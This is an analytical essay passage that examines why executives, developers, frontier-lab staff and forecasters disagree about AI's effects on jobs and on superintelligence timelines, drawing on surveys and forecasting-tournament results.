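In May 2026, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management software company Box, wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are so far from the last stage of the work (Angelo, 2026, *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering*). When they try an agent, they see what Levie calls the "happy path", where everything goes right. In an example that TechSpot repeats, an executive might describe a product to an AI and get an impressive prototype without ever having to review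 the code before customers use it. Similarly, AI can draft a contract quickly, but somebody still has to verify every term before the other side sees it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite Levie's argument, estimate that executives don't see 90% of the work. Suppose a new product takes 30 weeks, three for the prototype and 27 to make it secure, connect it to other systems and fix what testers find. If AI produces the prototype in an afternoon, the project still takes just over 27 weeks, but an executive who sees only the prototype may conclude that software development is nearly automatic. Narayanan and Kapoor think Jack Dorsey's statements about the layoffs at Block fit this pattern.

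If Levie is right, executives should report larger benefits from AI than their staff do. The consulting firm Section surveyed 5,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Canada in autumn 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday*. Futurism's *Workers Say AI Is Useless* gives the results by rank. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the software company Asana asked 1,000 Australian executives and workers to rate their employers' use of AI.

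| Survey | Measure | Executives or leaders | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section, autumn 2025 | AI saves no time | 2% | 40% |
| Section, autumn 2025 | AI saves more than 12 hours a week | 19% | 2% |
| BCG, June 2026 | Regular users who save at least a workday a week | 60% | 42% |
| Asana, October 2026 | Score for the organisation's use of AI, out of 100 | 75.2 | 58.2 |

Asana's results fit Levie's explanation especially well. The gap was about 23 points in organisations with at least 1,000 employees and about 12 points in smaller ones, where bosses are usually closer to the work.

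But the gap in reported savings may be real. Executives spend much of the week reading, summarising and drafting, and AI may save more time on those tasks than on their employees' work. BCG's figures also suggest that the type of work matters as well as rank. Among regular users with no management duties, 53% of IT staff reported saving at least a workday a week, about the same as managers in general (52%). METR's first trial is a reason to doubt all of these figures, since developers in it thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

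Other surveys don't show executives as the optimists. Atlassian found that heads of development spent more time correcting AI's output than developers did. Klement on Investing describes research in which businesses reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years, while American employees in a separate survey put the gain at 0.5%.

Fewer developers reported large time savings from AI in 2026 than in 2025, even though the models had improved. The share saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in Atlassian's surveys, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. *Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes* (Harris, 2026) describes mixed gains and growing frustration. Review and repair may have used up the time saved. Developers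 may also have forgotten how long things used to take, or the 68% may have been too high.

### What lab staff can see

Staff at the frontier labs have information that outside developers lack, including access to unreleased models and records of how quickly the models are improving. If this explains why they forecast early dates, outsiders given the same access should move towards their view. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to testing this, and most of its team found a much larger acceleration than they had expected.

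Early access to models can't explain the whole gap between forecasts of 2027 and the late 2050s, though, because Anthropic's staff were only months ahead of the public. Seeing AI speed up research could explain more of it, because it affects how fast people expect future progress to be.

Lab staff also work where agents perform best. In CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering*, Levie says agents took off in software engineering because the users were technical, the output was mostly checkable, and the agents could read all the code. Engineers can run tests to see whether a change broke anything, but there is no equivalent test for a contract. In most offices, people also have to ask permission for the data an agent needs.

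A lab engineer with well-tested code and almost unlimited use of the best models may therefore overestimate how soon agents will work well elsewhere. A developer at a bank, with a 20-year-old system and requirements that change every week, may underestimate how good agents already are under better conditions. Simon Willison's case helps test this explanation, because he doesn't work for a lab but is as impressed by agents as many lab employees are. His conditions are also unusually good, since he chooses his own projects and can describe exactly what he wants.

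### Money, jobs and status

AI companies need investors to believe that their products will do an enormous amount of work. Pallás, a software engineer, reads posts every day saying that AI will replace him in six months. He points out that some come from companies whose valuations rise when AI looks more powerful or more dangerous, and others from people who earn money from engagement. Companies that buy AI also have reasons to exaggerate. Fortune (2026) describes boards pressing chief executives to adopt it, and a "collective panic attack" among the heads of large companies. Developers have salaries and hard-won expertise to protect.

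Several people who sell AI don't predict mass replacement. If interests were the main explanation for the disagreement, we would expect them to predict it and the people who would lose from it to deny it. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, says developers are busier than ever. The head of an AI start-up told Shontell at Davos that AI would create more jobs than it replaced. Levie, who sells AI agents, thinks the story of mass job losses is wrong, according to Platformer's *The best argument I've heard for why AI won't take your job*.

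Levie's example is weaker than it looks, however, because he argues that agents will multiply the number of workers who use business software, which Box sells. A lab could use an alarming forecast to impress investors or a soothing one to avoid regulation. Critics can find a motive for almost any forecast, so knowing the motive rarely helps readers decide whether to believe the forecast.

Forecasts are better evidence when they come from people acting against their interests. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and his forecast gained him nothing obvious except attention. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei, who had a company to take public, replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". The AI Futures Project has no model to sell and gives dates at least as early as the labs' leaders do. Angelo reported that Sam Altman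 told an interviewer he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now and was "delighted" to be wrong, an admission that made AI look less disruptive.

Self-interest doesn't explain developers' doubts very well either. Beginners have more to fear from AI than veterans, but in JetBrains' survey they were more likely to rate AI's solutions above their own. In Section's survey, about two-thirds of ordinary workers said they felt anxious or overwhelmed about AI, which people in denial don't usually admit. Experienced developers do have more status to lose, but their doubts could also come from having seen more software fail.

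Interests seem to affect what people say in public. For example, employers' announcements about AI layoffs differ from what they report on forms in New York. But the incentives don't always favour exaggeration, since METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

Samrat X and Sharma conclude that AI's leaders may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still be as dangerous as they say. Similarly, an executive can exaggerate a forecast about jobs to raise money and still turn out to be right.

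### Extending trends and studying earlier technologies

Some forecasters extrapolate from how fast AI is improving, while others reason from electricity or the internet, which took decades to change how people live. Suppose two forecasters, one from each group, agree that AI will be able to do all of a developer's work by the end of 2028. The first expects companies to switch within two years because agents will be cheaper. The second expects the change to spread evenly over 15 years because companies have to reorganise, rewrite contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes. So although they agree about what AI will be able to do, the first expects almost no developers to be left at the end of 2033, and the second expects two-thirds of them still to have jobs.

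The philosopher Dan Williams compares the two approaches in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim predicts the direction of a change, as well as its speed and scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale.

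Williams leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle reproduce human abilities. But changes as large and fast as the three claims describe hardly ever happen, so believing the claims requires unusually good evidence. Williams admits he knows of no decisive argument against the claims. Sceptics must therefore accept that the enthusiasts may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

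His starting point depends on what he compares AI with. No earlier technology has brought a complete transformation within a few years, but recent predictions that AI's test scores would rise more slowly than enthusiasts expected have often been wrong. Agreement on direction also leaves the timing open, and someone choosing a career in 2026 needs to know whether AI will do a developer's whole job in 2028 or 2045.

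The same distinction applies to a public argument between Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that forecasters can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, one of them will eventually surpass people. His reply is a good argument about the direction of progress, but it doesn't give a date for when a model will surpass people. Pinker's point about experiments, like Hassabis's at Davos, is mainly a reason to expect slower progress.

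Forecasters can also agree about the next test score and disagree about what it means. Eli Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AI that can do everything. Erdil co-founded the automation company Mechanize, so he is another forecaster whose views his interests don't explain well.

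### Who joins a lab and who gets quoted

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to join a frontier lab than people who think it is overrated. Lab staff could therefore agree mainly because of who applied. The best test would be to compare researchers' forecasts from before they joined a lab with their forecasts a few years later, but none of the surveys mentioned here includes that comparison.

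Survey results from the wider AI community depend heavily on whom the organisers reach. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That is a harder milestone than the expert panel's AGI, because it seems to include physical work, but their median date was more than 20 years earlier. They also answered about a year before the panel did, when AI was much weaker. The harder milestone and the weaker AI should both have made their forecasts later than the panel's, so the selection of respondents probably explains most of the gap.

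Because people who believe a forecast are more likely to join the labs, a thousand lab employees who share it are much weaker evidence than a thousand people who reached it independently. The employees can still be right. People who thought the internet would matter were also more likely to join internet companies in the 1990s, and it did matter. People also leave labs for opposite reasons. Doubters may get bored, while Coxon left because he believed the forecasts.

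Journalists then select again, and the typical executive's forecast, a 1.2% cut in jobs in three years, makes a dull headline. The linguist Emily Bender complains that reporters treat industry insiders as the experts, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and put critics in a "sceptics box", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Coverage can also exaggerate AI's failings. Futurism reported in a headline that workers call AI useless, but only 40% of the non-managers in the survey said it saved them no time.

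### Which forecasters have done better?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

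| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results favour the specialists, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to one that comes from multiplying the ratios between the columns. That calculation assumes the results are independent, and they aren't, because language models improving faster than expected explains all four.

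Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but specialists did worse on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may generally expect fast progress in the technology they study, which happened to be right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

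Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This gives some support to people who extrapolate, although the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events.

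People who knew the field also did better in earlier forecasting contests run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers made better-calibrated forecasts in the second year (their stated odds matched results more closely), while superforecasters kept underestimating AI.

Epoch AI's survey covers a more recent period and includes AI's effects outside the laboratory. The 421 respondents made these forecasts for the end of 2025:

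| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% (72% after OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
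| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about the longer term. The revenue result counts against the sceptics' claim that AI is improving on tests without becoming more useful, because even these respondents, who were enthusiastic about AI, expected only about half the actual revenue.

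Several of the expert panel's forecasts have already proved too cautious. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is constant, and AI did it in 2026. In spring 2026 the experts expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR measured one of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds by 2028, so superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group.

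Enthusiasts have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics, but have sometimes expected advances too soon. Williams notes that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 held up surprisingly well. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. They were assessing their own forecast, though their estimate might have been higher if they had waited for METR's November findings.

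These results are weak evidence about who is right on superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk. The contests also compared specialists with generalists, and nobody has scored a representative group of executives against a group of developers. The tournament's next results are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

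AI may become the best forecaster. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. But forecast dates for superintelligence usually depend on a condition, such as nobody slowing development. About a year ago, AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and researchers are still measuring how much it has improved.

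### How much each explanation matters

The explanations overlap. A typical lab researcher uses unreleased models, may own shares in the company, extrapolates trends at work, and chose the job because AI seemed important. No survey can measure exactly how much each factor affects that person's forecast, so the weights below are rough judgements.

| Explanation | Argument about developers' jobs | Argument about superintelligence |
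|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Most of it | A small part |
| Different vantage points | A large part | A moderate part |
| Interests | Affects public statements and explanations of layoffs | A small part |
| Different methods | A moderate part, mainly about how fast companies will change | Most of it |
| Selection | Makes typical executives look more extreme than they are | A large part |

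The most informative cases are those where the explanations imply different forecasts, such as METR's staff, Erdil and the AI Futures Project. In all three, evidence and method predict the forecast better than financial interest does.
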